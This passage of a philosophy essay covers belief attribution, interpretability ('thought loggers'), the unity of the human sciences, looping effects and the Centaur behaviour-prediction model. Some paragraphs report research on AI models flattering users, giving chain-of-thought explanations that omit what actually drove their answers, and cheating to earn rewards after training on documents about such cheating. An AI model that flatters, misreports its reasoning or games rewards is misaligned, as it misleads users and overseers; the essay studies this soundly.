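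Defining a belief as a brain state would lead to a similar problem. Suppose neuroscientists find a state that everyone who believes in life on Mars has been in so far. Then they meet a woman who is in this state but sincerely denies that there is life on Mars and bets against it. By our ordinary standards, she doesn't have the belief. The neuroscientists could insist that she does because of her brain state, but Davidson would say that they were no longer talking about belief.

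Davidson acknowledged that physical measurement also has rules. If one rod is longer than a second and the second is longer than a third, the first must be longer than the third, or we aren't measuring length. That rule doesn't prevent strict laws about length, so he had to explain why rationality would prevent strict laws about belief. His answer was that the standards of rationality have no counterpart in physics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes the underlying question as how far we have to rely on our own, perhaps parochial, standards of rationality when we explain other people.

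Davidson's argument is weaker if those standards can be written down. Savage wrote some of them down as conditions on preferences, and Yamin and colleagues turned others into a statistical test that anyone can apply. But no real believer meets these conditions perfectly, and we have no exact rule for which departures to tolerate. Davidson's argument is strongest where an interpreter has to decide this.

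### Laws that have exceptions

Even if Davidson is right, a science of belief may still be possible. Fodor argued in *Special Sciences* (1974) that every science other than basic physics has laws with exceptions. His example was Gresham's law, roughly that bad money drives good money out of circulation. Money can be silver coins, paper notes or entries in a bank's computer. A physical description of all of these would be an enormous list of things that have nothing in common except that people use them as money. Economists would gain nothing by replacing "money" with this list.

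Fodor also explained how a law can have exceptions when the physical laws underneath it have none. Consider the rule that someone who wants to stay dry, and believes an umbrella will keep her dry, takes an umbrella. Many different brain states can realise this belief and desire, and physical laws determine what follows from each. Almost all of these states lead to movements that count as taking the umbrella. But if she has a stroke at the door, her brain state leads to something else, and the psychological rule fails even though every physical law still holds.

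Davidson can accept all this, since he denied only that psychology has strict laws. But other sciences also use laws that are not strict. Geologists say that a winding river erodes its outer bank, which is false if the river freezes or dries up. Even the rule that heat flows from a hot block of iron to a cold one is overwhelmingly probable rather than certain. If belief could be measured as well as temperature, the lack of strict laws would not matter much.

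Jaegwon Kim raised a more serious problem for Fodor in 1992. Jade is the name of two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every piece of jade we had tested was jadeite, we would have learned little about nephrite. If belief likewise has very different physical bases in people and machines, confirming a law in people may give us little reason to expect it to hold for machines.

Fodor's supporters can answer that different things may behave alike because something has selected them for the same job, as people select things that work as money. We can test whether this is true of belief. Smolin and Wilder's predictions, for instance, were less accurate for weaker language models, so the laws of belief may apply to only some machines.

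### Can a stone run any program?

Fodor's reply assumes that we can say which physical systems realise a given belief. According to functionalists, this depends on how a system's states cause one another, and some of them compared these states to those of a computer program. Hilary Putnam was one of the first to do so. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), he rejected the idea, with this argument:

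1. If the computer model of the mind is right, what a system believes depends on which program it runs.
2. A system runs a program if we can match its physical states to the program's states so that they follow one another in the right order.
3. We can do this for any ordinary physical system and any program with finitely many states.
4. So if running the right program were enough for belief, a stone would have every belief that a program could give it.

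For example, suppose a stone in the sun warms by a tenth of a degree each minute, from 20.0 to 20.4 degrees. A program switches between "on" and "off", starting with "on". If we say that the stone is "on" at 20.0, 20.2 and 20.4 degrees and "off" at 20.1 and 20.3, it goes through the same series of states as the program. If we group the temperatures differently, it goes through the series 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, as the counting robot's counter might. Putnam's proof requires that a system never returns to exactly the same physical state. He thought this was true of ordinary objects because outside influences keep changing them.

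A system's inputs and outputs limit which programs we can match it to. But Putnam argued that any system runs every program that would produce its outputs from its inputs. If so, Block's look-up table would run the same program as a person who gave the same replies, and nothing about the mind would depend on what happens inside the system.

Several philosophers replied that whether a system runs a program also depends on what it would do in other conditions. If the robot's sensor had read "closed" instead of "open", its count would have gone down. Our matching for the stone covers only the temperatures it actually reached, so we can't use it to work out what state the stone would have been in if a cloud had cooled it.

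In 1996 Chalmers showed that this condition alone is too weak. A device with a reliable clock and a dial with many settings meets it for any program that takes no input, because we can assign a setting to each possible starting state and then label the device's later states as the program requires. Chalmers therefore added that the program's states must have parts, each matched to a different part of the physical system, and that the physical parts must affect one another as the program specifies. A chess program with a separate record for each of the 64 squares needs 64 physical parts that change in the right way whenever any piece moves. A stone doesn't have such parts, and Block's table doesn't have the same parts as a person's brain.

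Casares (2019) replies differently in *The Intention of Intention*, arguing that Putnam's proof assumes an ideal interpreter, who can use any matching without effort and has no reason to prefer one to another. Humans, however, have limited time and want to stay alive. In his example, someone with godlike powers could interpret the molecules of a hand grenade as a word processor and write a paper on it, but humans should use the interpretation in the technical manual, under which the grenade explodes on impact.

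A dog has no manual for interpreting its brain, but Casares thinks we can interpret it by what helps the dog survive. Suppose that a certain pattern in a dog's brain occurs exactly when its heart speeds up, and often when it sees the neighbour's cat. We could match the pattern to the faster heartbeat, which brings the dog's muscles the oxygen they need for running. We could also match it to a program that deletes the second letter of a word, but deleting letters would do nothing for the dog.

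Casares's reply explains why nobody treats a stone as a computer. But the effort an interpretation takes shows only how useful it is to us, not whether it is true, and he accepts that his view makes science subjective. His point about survival is similar to Millikan's account of functions and has the same difficulty with language models, which don't have to keep themselves alive. The engineers' manual for a language model explains which voltages count as ones and zeros, but not what the trained activations are about.

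Chalmers's condition is more useful because it refers only to the machine, but it doesn't give every machine a single interpretation. Suppose a circuit gives a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. If high means "true", the circuit computes "and". If low means "true", it computes "or", because its output is low whenever at least one input is. The circuit's causal structure is the same under both interpretations, so to choose between them we have to look at what the circuit is connected to, such as smoke detectors that give a high voltage when there is smoke.

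### Is belief like phlogiston?

Quine and Davidson continued to use the concept of belief in everyday life. Paul Churchland thought that we should expect to give it up. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), he argued along these lines:

1. Folk psychology is a theory, made up of rules about what people with certain beliefs and desires do, so it could be false.
2. It doesn't explain sleep, mental illness, learning or differences in intelligence, and it has hardly changed since ancient Greece.
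3. It doesn't fit together with neuroscience and the rest of biology.
4. When a theory has this kind of record, science tends to replace it and to stop believing in the things it described.
5. So a mature neuroscience will probably show that there are no beliefs or desires.

A common objection is that Churchland refutes himself, since he seems to *believe* that there are no beliefs. This objection assumes the theory he is attacking. He compared it to arguing that anyone who denies the existence of vital spirit must be dead, because all living things contain it.

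A better objection is that folk psychology is very successful at what people use it for. If a friend says she will meet you at the station at six, you can predict where she will be at six more easily than any neuroscientist could from a brain scan. Folk psychology doesn't explain sleep, but this is not a failure, because sleep is outside its subject, just as earthquakes are outside the subject of economics.

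The fourth step is also hasty. Chemists dropped phlogiston, and physicists dropped caloric, the fluid that heat was once supposed to be. But physicists kept temperature, although they changed their account of what it is. A theory can be wrong about what underlies a quantity even when the quantity is real. Whether belief is more like caloric or temperature depends on whether better theories still need something that explains most of what belief is now used to explain.

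In 1990 William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon applied the argument to neural networks. They trained a small network to classify 16 sentences such as "Dogs have fur" as true or false. All the information was spread over the same weights, so they couldn't point to any part of the network as its belief that dogs have fur. When they trained another network on the same 16 sentences plus one more, its weights were different throughout. In everyday explanations we treat beliefs as separate causes. For example, someone may have two good reasons to go to her office but go because of only one of them. Ramsey, Stich and Garon concluded that if the human mind works like their network, we have no beliefs.

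Later experiments suggest that larger networks are easier to separate into parts. For example, Anthropic's researchers changed a model's answers about France by replacing a single pattern. Chalmers also thinks that a system can have beliefs even if its architecture isn't built around them. He agrees with Churchland that "belief" and "desire" may be crude categories, and expects researchers to refine or replace them. But he doubts that we could explain people or AI systems without something like goals and models of the world. In a blog post, Goedecke describes the opposite view, that the concepts researchers now find in AI models aren't real and later work will reveal how the models actually think.

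### A running record of a system's thoughts

Chalmers wants researchers to build a thought logger, a program that takes the full computational details of an AI system and lists its propositional attitudes as they change. For a chess system, the log might show the goal of winning, then a judgement with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to a certain square will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move itself. A more advanced version would also record the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism that produced it.

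The list can't be complete, because someone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or Napoleon is alive, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests recording only active attitudes, or letting researchers search for the ones they care about.

He distinguishes two kinds of evidence about what a state represents. One is *information*: a state that occurs when there are cats around may represent cats. The other is *use*: if strengthening a state makes the system look for cats or talk about them, this also suggests that the state represents cats. He thinks that information works best for perception and use for abstract concepts such as democracy, and that a complete theory will probably need both. None of the existing methods is close to a thought logger:

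| Method | What it offers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | They can read whether a given proposition is true | Researchers must choose each proposition in advance and know the right answers for training; goals are harder to read than beliefs |
| Sparse autoencoders | They find millions of features that nobody chose in advance | They mostly find single concepts, not propositions or attitudes |
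| Chains of thought | They consist of whole sentences, sometimes with goals and probabilities | They can be false or incomplete, and exist only for systems that reason in this way |

Some researchers have made probes more flexible by reading the parts of a proposition separately. In 2024 Jiahai Feng and colleagues trained one probe to find names and another to find countries, and used another method to work out which name the network had connected with which country. They could then recover from a text about several people, for example, that Greg lives in Italy. But the method still covers only the kinds of fact they designed it for.

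A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to copy a model's activations through a very large middle layer. Almost every unit in that layer is zero at any one time, which makes each unit more likely to stand for one thing. Anthropic used an autoencoder with 34 million units on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. Chalmers reports that only about 100 were active at a time and that just under half seemed to have a clear meaning. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and Claude talked about the bridge obsessively when researchers strengthened that unit. But the unit also responded to other bridges, and Claude had helped to interpret the units. Another unit was active when the model flattered people. The model needn't have been thinking about flattery, since people can flatter without having the concept.

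A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always "A". The models tended to choose "A" for the next question too, but explained their choice without mentioning the pattern. A log based on their explanations would have left out the pattern's influence.

### Is there a single correct log?

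These are practical problems, which better methods might solve. Marcus Ashby raises a problem of principle in *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a poster for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP). Suppose a system has whatever attitudes make the best sense of its behaviour and internal organisation. As Quine and Davidson argued, several incompatible sets of attitudes may then fit equally well. If so, there is no unique sequence of beliefs and desires to record, and a thought log depends partly on choices its designers made beforehand. Ashby concludes that we must either reject this account of attitudes or find stricter rules for choosing between interpretations.

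The answer depends on how much evidence we allow. Davidson's interpreter had only behaviour. In 1974 David Lewis replied by imagining that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis thought that if two very different interpretations of Karl met all our requirements for a correct interpretation perfectly, this would show only that we hadn't found all the requirements. But he allowed that perhaps no interpretation would fit Karl perfectly and several compromises would be equally good. Researchers who study a language model with published weights are nearly in the position Lewis imagined.

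Access to a network's internals rules out some interpretations. The network trained on Othello moves could represent squares as black or white, or as belonging to the current player or the opponent. If we know whose turn it is, we can convert either description into the other, and both fit the network's moves. But Friedman and Duede report that simple linear probes work much better for "mine" and "yours" than for "black" and "white", which is a good reason to use "mine" and "yours" in a log.

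How much we can learn about a system's beliefs by looking inside it depends on what it contains. The counting robot contains only a counter and a threshold, so even someone who has seen the whole circuit can't tell whether it takes its sensor to be right 80 or 90 per cent of the time. They could tell if the robot stored the figure 0.8 for its sensor's reliability and used it in every calculation.

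Anna's choices between ice cream and biscuits are a harder case. They fit a credence in rain of either 0.3 or 0.6, given suitable utilities, and giving her more evidence wouldn't help us choose between the two. If she hears a forecast that is four times as likely before rain as before dry weather, the first credence rises to about 0.63 and the second to about 0.86, but both attributions still predict the same choices.

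Now suppose that Anna is a neural network, and that researchers find a state that changes with the weather forecast but not with the quality of the ice cream. This state is a good candidate for her credence in rain, but they still have to decide whether its present value stands for 0.3 or 0.6. If it rains on 30 per cent of the days when the state has this value, they will naturally choose 0.3. They are then assuming that Anna's credences are about right, which is Davidson's principle of charity again. So even with full access to the network, they need a rule of interpretation to assign a number to the state.

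It can also be unclear what type of attitude a system has, even when researchers know the mechanism. The philosopher Iwan Williams discussed how, when Claude writes a rhyming couplet, its features for "cat" still influence how it writes the line even after it has apparently settled on "hat" as the last word. Williams took this as evidence that the model lacks the commitment of a human intention. Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a second plan in mind and act in a way that leaves it open. Both sides agree on the facts about the network but disagree about what counts as an intention.

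Content may also depend on things outside the system. Putnam imagined a distant planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical. He argued that people there who say "water" mean that liquid, even if their brains are just like ours. Chalmers suggests that a thought logger could take facts about the environment as input. It could also record content in a way that doesn't depend on those facts, such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water".

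The remaining uncertainty matters most when a system is inconsistent. The model that learned a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but called it an error when criticising a text. One log could record that the model believes the false law and recognises what a textbook would say, while another could record that it believes the true law and follows its training when it calculates. It would be more accurate to record which law the model relies on in each task, without attributing a general belief to it. Chalmers similarly suggests that models whose answers depend on the prompt may have beliefs only relative to a context.

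Designers of a thought logger could therefore adopt McCarthy's rule that a machine believes something only if every reasonably good assignment of beliefs includes it. The log would contain fewer and vaguer entries. After the counting robot gets an "open" reading, the log couldn't give an exact credence, but it could still record that the robot has become more confident that the door is open.

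## Can the human sciences be unified with natural science?

A historian may write that Caesar crossed the Rubicon because he was ambitious. She is explaining his action by what he wanted and believed, though she has no log of his thoughts to check. History, sociology and much of psychology depend on such explanations. Philosophers call these disciplines the human sciences, and have argued since the nineteenth century about whether they can form one science with physics, chemistry and biology.

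"One science" can mean several things. Unity of method means that all the sciences use the same standards of evidence and explanation. Unity of laws means that the laws of psychology and sociology follow from those of biology, and ultimately physics. Unity of subject matter means that people and societies consist of the same things as everything else, with no added soul or "group mind". We can accept one kind without the others. Davidson, for example, accepted unity of subject matter but rejected unity of laws. None of the philosophers below relies on an immaterial soul, so they disagree mainly about method and laws.

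### Explaining and understanding

Wilhelm Dilthey wrote in 1894 that we explain nature but understand the life of the mind. When mercury rises in a tube, we see one event follow another and have to guess what connects them. But someone grieving for a friend doesn't need a hypothesis to connect her grief with the death, because she experiences the connection. Dilthey thought historians could extend this understanding to other people by studying their letters, works and actions.

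In the same year, Wilhelm Windelband contrasted sciences that look for general laws with those that describe particular events. He pointed out that we can often study the same thing in both ways. A geologist can ask how volcanoes work in general or what happened at Vesuvius in AD 79. Windelband put psychology with the natural sciences because it looks for general laws, even though its subject is the mind. His contrast therefore doesn't match the division between sciences of nature and sciences of the mind.

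Dilthey's contrast between explaining nature and understanding people does separate the human sciences from natural science, but understanding can mislead us. We may feel that we understand why a friend resigned, and later find out that she left because she was ill. Carl Hempel concluded that putting ourselves in someone's place is a good way to think of explanations, but we still have to test them like any others.

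### Hempel and the Dust Bowl

Hempel argued in 1942 that historians use general laws in the same way as physicists. Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) gives an example from physics. If we plunge a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops for a moment before it rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room in the tube, and then the mercury warms and expands more than the glass did. This explanation combines particular conditions (a glass tube, some mercury, hot water) with laws about how heat spreads and materials expand, and from these together we can deduce that the mercury will drop and then rise.

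Hempel thought that every scientific explanation has this form. One of his historical examples was the migration from the Dust Bowl, the part of the Great Plains that drought and dust storms ruined in the 1930s. We can set it out as follows:

1. Drought and dust storms made life increasingly precarious for farmers in the Dust Bowl.
2. California seemed to them to offer much better living conditions.
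3. Populations migrate to regions that seem to offer better living conditions.
4. So the farmers migrated to California.

The third statement has exceptions, so it doesn't establish the conclusion. Chicago Booth Review's *Busting myths about dust bowl* reports that 46 per cent of residents left the Dust Bowl counties between 1930 and 1940, so more than half stayed. In the 1920s, before the dust storms, 38 per cent left, so many of the later departures probably had other causes. Farmers were less likely to move than other occupational groups, and the common picture of a mass movement to California is wrong.

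Hempel admitted that this law would be hard to state accurately. We could replace it with the claim that worse conditions make people more likely to leave. Long and Siu (2016), in *Refugees From Dust and Shrinking Land*, found support for this in census records. People left the Dust Bowl at a much higher rate than other parts of the country, and groups that usually stay put, such as parents of young children, were as likely to go as anyone else. But we can't deduce from the weaker law that any particular family left. Hempel called an incomplete explanation like this an "explanation sketch", which further research should fill in.

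Dray (1957), in *Laws and Explanation in History*, doubted that filling in the missing laws would improve a historian's explanation. Suppose a historian says that Louis XIV died unpopular because his policies harmed France. She wouldn't accept that all rulers who harm their countries become unpopular, so we keep adding details of Louis's policies and situation to the law. In the end it covers only Louis, and adds nothing to what she told us about him. Other laws are true but too trivial for a historian to write down. Karl Popper, for example, explained the first partition of Poland, in 1772, by the law that an army with vastly more men defeats one that is otherwise about equal.

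*Hempel after 70 years* (2012) argues that no one will ever find better laws, because social events depend on people who decide in many different ways. Some act out of self-interest, some follow their religion, and some copy their neighbours. The essay recommends looking instead for mechanisms that recur in different combinations. For example, the sociologists Doug McAdam, Sidney Tarrow and Charles Tilly observed that third parties influence both strikes and ethnic movements, although these begin and end quite differently. A supporter of Hempel can reply that a mechanism must work fairly regularly to explain anything, but this is much less regularity than Hempel asked for.

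Dray thought that historians usually explain an action by showing that it was the sensible thing to do, given how the agent saw the situation. Hempel answered that this shows only what would have been sensible. He argued that explaining why the agent actually did it also requires a generalisation, that the agent was disposed to act sensibly in such situations. Dennett's method of predicting behaviour depends on the same assumption.

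### Weber's two requirements

Max Weber, writing in the early twentieth century, wanted sociologists to interpret people's actions and also to explain their causes. He argued that early Calvinists, who believed that God had already decided whom to save, looked for signs of their own salvation in successful work. They therefore worked hard and saved their money, which helped capitalism to develop. Weber warned that an interpretation like this can make perfect sense and still be false, so we have to check it, for instance by comparing places that were alike except in religion. He would also say that if we found that Calvinist towns grew rich, we wouldn't understand why until we could connect this with something Calvinists thought or wanted.

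His approach suits the Dust Bowl. Perhaps farmers stayed because they would have lost their land by leaving. If so, landowners should have stayed more often than tenants, which researchers could check.

Peter Winch objected to this kind of check in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958). He argued that social rules determine what action someone is performing. A cross on a piece of paper is a vote only in a society with elections, and only if the person who makes it has some idea of what voting is. We could not learn this by measuring the hand's movement. Chemists decide among themselves what counts as the same substance, but a sociologist counting votes or prayers has to use the voters' or worshippers' own idea of what counts as the same act. If she has misunderstood them, Winch said, she needs a better interpretation, not more statistics. He added that someone could know how probable every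 word of Chinese is without understanding Chinese or even knowing it is a language.

Language models now translate Chinese after training mainly on which tokens follow which. Winch's claim was about what understanding is, so this doesn't refute him, but the statistics of a language evidently contain more of its rules than his example suggests. His main argument also proves less than he wanted. An act is a theft only because of the rules of property, but a criminologist who knows those rules can still ask whether unemployment causes thefts.

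Charles Taylor went further in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971), attacking political scientists who wanted to build on "brute data", facts that anyone could record without interpreting them. He contrasted societies in which independent parties negotiate over their separate interests with a traditional village that decides by consensus. A survey could record what each villager thinks of each decision, but it wouldn't reveal that they have no practice of negotiation, because such a practice consists of shared ideas, not individual opinions. He also thought we can defend one interpretation only by appealing to others, so if someone doesn't see why it makes sense, there may be no neutral way to settle the matter.

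If this were always true, no definition of belief could meet the requirement that two people who disagree should get the same result when they apply it. But rival interpretations often lead to different predictions. If one observer thinks the villagers are negotiating and another thinks they are seeking consensus, they should expect different things to happen when somebody walks out of the meeting.

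Taylor had a separate argument about prediction. Astronomers describe the past and the future in the same terms when they predict an eclipse, but people invent new concepts and then live by them. Nobody could have predicted the first strike in detail without already having the idea of a strike. This rules out some long-range predictions in history, but not the prediction that more people will leave a region after a drought.

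### From societies to particles

A historian could use the same methods as a physicist without deriving anything from physics. In *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis* (1958), Oppenheim and Putnam proposed to connect the laws of the different sciences. They arranged the objects of science in six levels, from top to bottom: social groups, multicellular organisms, cells, molecules, atoms and elementary particles. Everything above the bottom level consists of parts from the level below. A theory about the parts reduces a theory about the wholes if it explains every observation the other explains and is at least as well organised.

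If theories about neurons explain the laws of psychology, chemistry explains neurons, and atomic physics explains chemistry, then physics explains the laws of psychology. Oppenheim and Putnam claimed only that each of these reductions might succeed. They thought it hopelessly impractical to derive one person's behaviour directly from her particles.

Oppenheim and Putnam also allowed a theory at each level to use only the terms that scientists already use for that level. Otherwise, we could invent a property called "Tran", which an atom has if it belongs to something transparent, and then "explain" why water is transparent by saying that its atoms have Tran. We could similarly "explain" a belief that it will rain by saying that every neuron in the brain belongs to someone who believes it will rain.

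Their best evidence came from the lower levels, such as the discovery of how DNA copies itself. For the step from minds to cells, they cited Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's networks of simple artificial neurons, which either fire or don't. These networks can carry out any fixed sequence of logical steps. For societies, they could cite little beyond economics and insects, whose division into castes might depend on hormones. They classed even Weber as a reductionist, because he explained the power of some leaders by saying that people enjoy working under them.

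One of Oppenheim and Putnam's economic examples was Gresham's law. People who own both worn and full-weight coins spend the worn ones and keep the others, so the law follows from individual choices. Fodor used the same law to argue that economics doesn't reduce to physics. Both can be right, because Fodor's difficulty arises when we try to define money physically, and Oppenheim and Putnam were only reducing markets to individuals. But even that reduction uses a social concept, since nobody could prefer to spend worn coins in a society without money. By their own rule, the reduction succeeds only if "money" belongs to the ordinary vocabulary for describing individuals.

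*Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism* notes that reductionists claim a completed physics could explain societies in principle, not that today's physics does. Language models are an unusual test of this claim because engineers already know their lowest level completely, yet researchers still have to study their behaviour much as psychologists study people's. Wilder expects that language models, like people, will need descriptions at several levels, from everyday talk of beliefs down to mechanisms. Although these levels all describe the same system, that hasn't given us the laws that would connect them.

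### Can a reason cause an action?

Hempel and Weber both treated a person's reasons as causes of what she does. In the 1950s and early 1960s, many philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein thought this was a confusion. They argued roughly as follows:

1. A cause and its effect are separate, so we can learn only from experience that one leads to the other.
2. It is part of the meaning of "Anna intends to ring the bell now" that she will ring it unless something stops her or she changes her mind.
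3. So her intention and her action are not separate in the required way, and the intention doesn't cause the action.

Davidson replied in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). Suppose Anna gives money to charity while her employer is watching. She wants to help the poor and to impress him, but she gives only because she wants to impress him. Both reasons would justify the gift. Davidson argued that her actual reason is the one that caused her to give.

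He also denied that a logical connection between descriptions of two events rules out a causal connection between the events themselves. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by logic, but if the cause was a faulty wire, the wire still caused the fire.

Georg Henrik von Wright gave a more careful version of the older argument in *Explanation and Understanding* (1971). Suppose Anna sets out because she intends to catch the six o'clock train and thinks she must leave now to do so. Von Wright argued that we can't check her intention and her action separately. To know that she is setting out for the train, and not just going for a walk, we have to know what she intends, and our evidence for what she intends is mostly what she does. He accepted that someone might have the intention and fail to act, so the connection between the two is necessary only in retrospect, once the action has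 taken place.

But the way we find out about two things doesn't settle whether one causes the other. We often judge how hot a room is by the height of the mercury, but the heat makes the mercury rise. Davidson's account has a more serious gap, which he pointed out himself in 1973. A climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight. Realising that he could let go unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he didn't let go on purpose. For the act to be intentional, the desire and belief would have had to cause the movement in the right way, and Davidson despaired of saying what that way is.

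Experiments on neural networks suggest that a state can have both a logical and a causal connection to what a system does. When Anthropic's researchers replaced "France" with "China" inside a model, the change caused it to give answers that logically fitted the new content. Someone who agrees with Winch can still deny that the state is a *reason*, on the grounds that only participants in a social practice have reasons.

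### Classifications that change what they classify

Even if reasons are causes, the philosopher Ian Hacking saw a difference between studying people and studying things, because people, unlike things, may change when others classify them. His best-known example is multiple personality. Around 1970, psychiatrists knew of only a few recent cases, but twenty years later every large North American town had many patients with the diagnosis. Early patients had two or three personalities each, and within about a decade the average was 17. In what Hacking called a looping effect, patients learned from doctors, books and television how people with the condition behave, and doctors then revised their descriptions to fit the new patients.

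Language models learn from text that includes a great deal about AI, so something similar could happen to them. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots, including one that replied in German. When asked to respond as that chatbot, a model could do so in German, though it had seen no examples of the chatbot's replies. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained models on invented documents that discussed Claude's supposed tendency to cheat to earn rewards. The documents didn't demonstrate any cheating, but the models cheated more afterwards. The further training that developers normally use removed the worst of the cheating.

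So descriptions of AI can change how AI systems behave. This becomes a loop when people write about one model and developers train the next on what they wrote. The loop needn't involve anything like a patient's wish to make sense of her life, and for a network with fixed weights it operates mainly between versions. Researchers can also measure the effect in a way Hacking couldn't, by training two copies of a network, one with the descriptions and one without. In both people and machines, a looping effect makes a measurement go out of date, but it doesn't make the measurement wrong at the time it was taken.

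### Purposes, programs and skill

Seven years before his essay on interpretation, Taylor had argued in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964) that purposes and mechanisms compete as explanations. When we explain behaviour by a purpose, we say that it happened because it was needed to reach a goal, whereas the goal plays no part in a mechanical explanation. If mechanical laws were the basic ones, Taylor thought, talk of purposes would at best be a convenient summary. He argued that mechanical laws are not basic to animal behaviour, and that psychologists had failed to explain it by connections between stimuli and movements. For instance, rats that had learned to run through a maze could swim through it after experimenters flooded it, although swimming requires different movements.

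Margaret Boden replied in *Purposive Explanation in Psychology* (1972) that computer programs show how the two kinds of explanation fit together. A program can store a description of its goal, compare it with the present situation, choose a step that reduces the difference, and try another if something blocks it. We can explain the step by the goal or by the circuits, and both explanations can be correct. Boden agreed with Taylor that we can't translate "it is trying to win" into a statement about circuits, but she held that purposes still depend on mechanisms.

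Taylor's supporters could answer that the purpose in such a program belongs to the programmer. That answer is weaker for a trained network. The program that ran past the coin to the end of the level did something its developers hadn't intended, and it got past obstacles in levels it had never seen, though every step of its computation was arithmetic. If this behaviour is purposive, then purpose and mechanism are compatible. Anyone who denies that it is purposive needs some further difference between the program and the rats. Taylor later proposed that things matter to people and animals but not to machines. That may be true, but it doesn't show that purposive behaviour has no mechanism.

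Doyle expected AI to make psychology more precise, because a theorist who has to write a theory as a working program can't use vague words to cover its gaps. He regarded cognitive science as the study of all possible minds, and human psychology as the part that studies human minds. He left open whether human minds are mechanical. On this approach, one theory could cover people and machines without reducing either to physics.

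Hubert Dreyfus doubted that anyone could write such programs. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that people know what is relevant in a situation without following rules. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, its past races and its jockey. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner, and either could decide the race. No list of relevant facts is complete, and rules for when to look beyond the list would need further rules for when to apply them. Dreyfus thought that people avoid this problem because they have bodies, needs and skills built up over a lifetime.

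Trained networks support part of Dreyfus's argument. Researchers spent decades writing rules for relevance by hand, but the systems that now handle such cases well learned from examples instead. A language model told about the allergy will usually treat it as relevant. This also counts against his stronger claim that a machine would need something like a human body and human needs to recognize what matters. A network does follow exact rules, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, not rules about horses. Dreyfus had allowed that a computer might in principle simulate the physical processes in a brain, so he could accept rules of that kind. He denied that there was a set of rules that people could read as a theory of skill, and trained networks haven't provided one.

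Boden and Doyle could treat a program as a theory because somebody had to write each step. A trained network can work well without anyone having a theory of what it does, and psychologists now face this problem with networks that model people.

### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, a model that predicts what people will do in psychological experiments. Most models in psychology cover one kind of task. A theory of how people choose between gambles, for example, doesn't explain how they plan or remember. Binz and colleagues wrote out 160 experiments as text, in which 60,092 participants made more than ten million choices. A transcript might describe two slot machines, then list which one the participant chose each time and how many points they won.

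To build Centaur, the researchers started with Llama 3.1 70B, kept its weights fixed, and added new weights equal to 0.15 per cent of the total. They trained only the new weights, and only to predict the participants' responses, not the instructions. They used data from 90 per cent of the participants for training and tested Centaur on the rest.

Each model's score was the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what people actually did, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, specialised psychological models 0.56 and the original Llama 0.58. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64, 57 and 56 per cent for the actual choice. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment.

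Centaur also did well on experiments that weren't in its training data. It had been trained on a task framed as a story about spaceships, and it predicted people's choices better than the other models when the same task was framed as a story about magic carpets. It had never been trained on a task with three slot machines, but when tested on one, it gave the actual choice a typical probability of about 66 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for the specialised model, which is barely above guessing. In another test, it predicted people's moves in economic games with 64 per cent accuracy but those of an artificial player with only 35 per cent. Human participants had also been worse at predicting the artificial player.

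Helmholtz Munich, the lead researcher's institute, makes a large claim for Centaur in the title *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*. The main criticism is that predicting behaviour doesn't explain it. Harbour towns predicted tides from tables of earlier tides long before Newton explained why tides occur. Hempel would also have denied that Centaur explains behaviour, because nobody can state a well-confirmed law from which its predictions follow. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and others have questioned even whether Centaur resembles people. A model that worked as human memory does should fail where people fail, but they reported that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people usually manage about seven.

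Binz and colleagues don't claim to have a theory yet, but say the next step is to turn Centaur into one. To show how Centaur might help, they describe an experiment in which participants chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had rated as good or bad. They used DeepSeek-R1, a language model that generates reasoning before its answer, to produce a hypothesis from the data. The hypothesis was that people choose the product with more good ratings and follow the most reliable expert only if there is a tie. The researchers turned this into a formula, which fitted the choices better than the three formulas in the original study but much worse than Centaur, scoring 181.7 to Centaur's 72.5 on a measure where lower is better.

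The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the formula missed. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations. The new formula scored 71.7, as good as Centaur, and is still readable. In this case, they used Centaur's unexplained predictions to find an explanation. But the task had only two options and four ratings, and it isn't clear that a readable formula exists for everything else Centaur predicts.

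The data are also limited, since participants came mostly from rich Western countries and the collection leaves out experiments that can't be put into words. Whalen reports in *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior* that Binz himself said other researchers still need to validate the model.

Centaur is a success for unity of method, because researchers tested it on people and tasks it hadn't seen, as any natural scientist would want. But it doesn't connect psychology to physics or answer Winch's argument. In the experiments Centaur models, the instructions settle what every action means, so pressing "N" is choosing lottery N. A historian with a film of a crowd raising their hands has to find out whether they were voting, surrendering or greeting someone before she knows what choices there are to predict.
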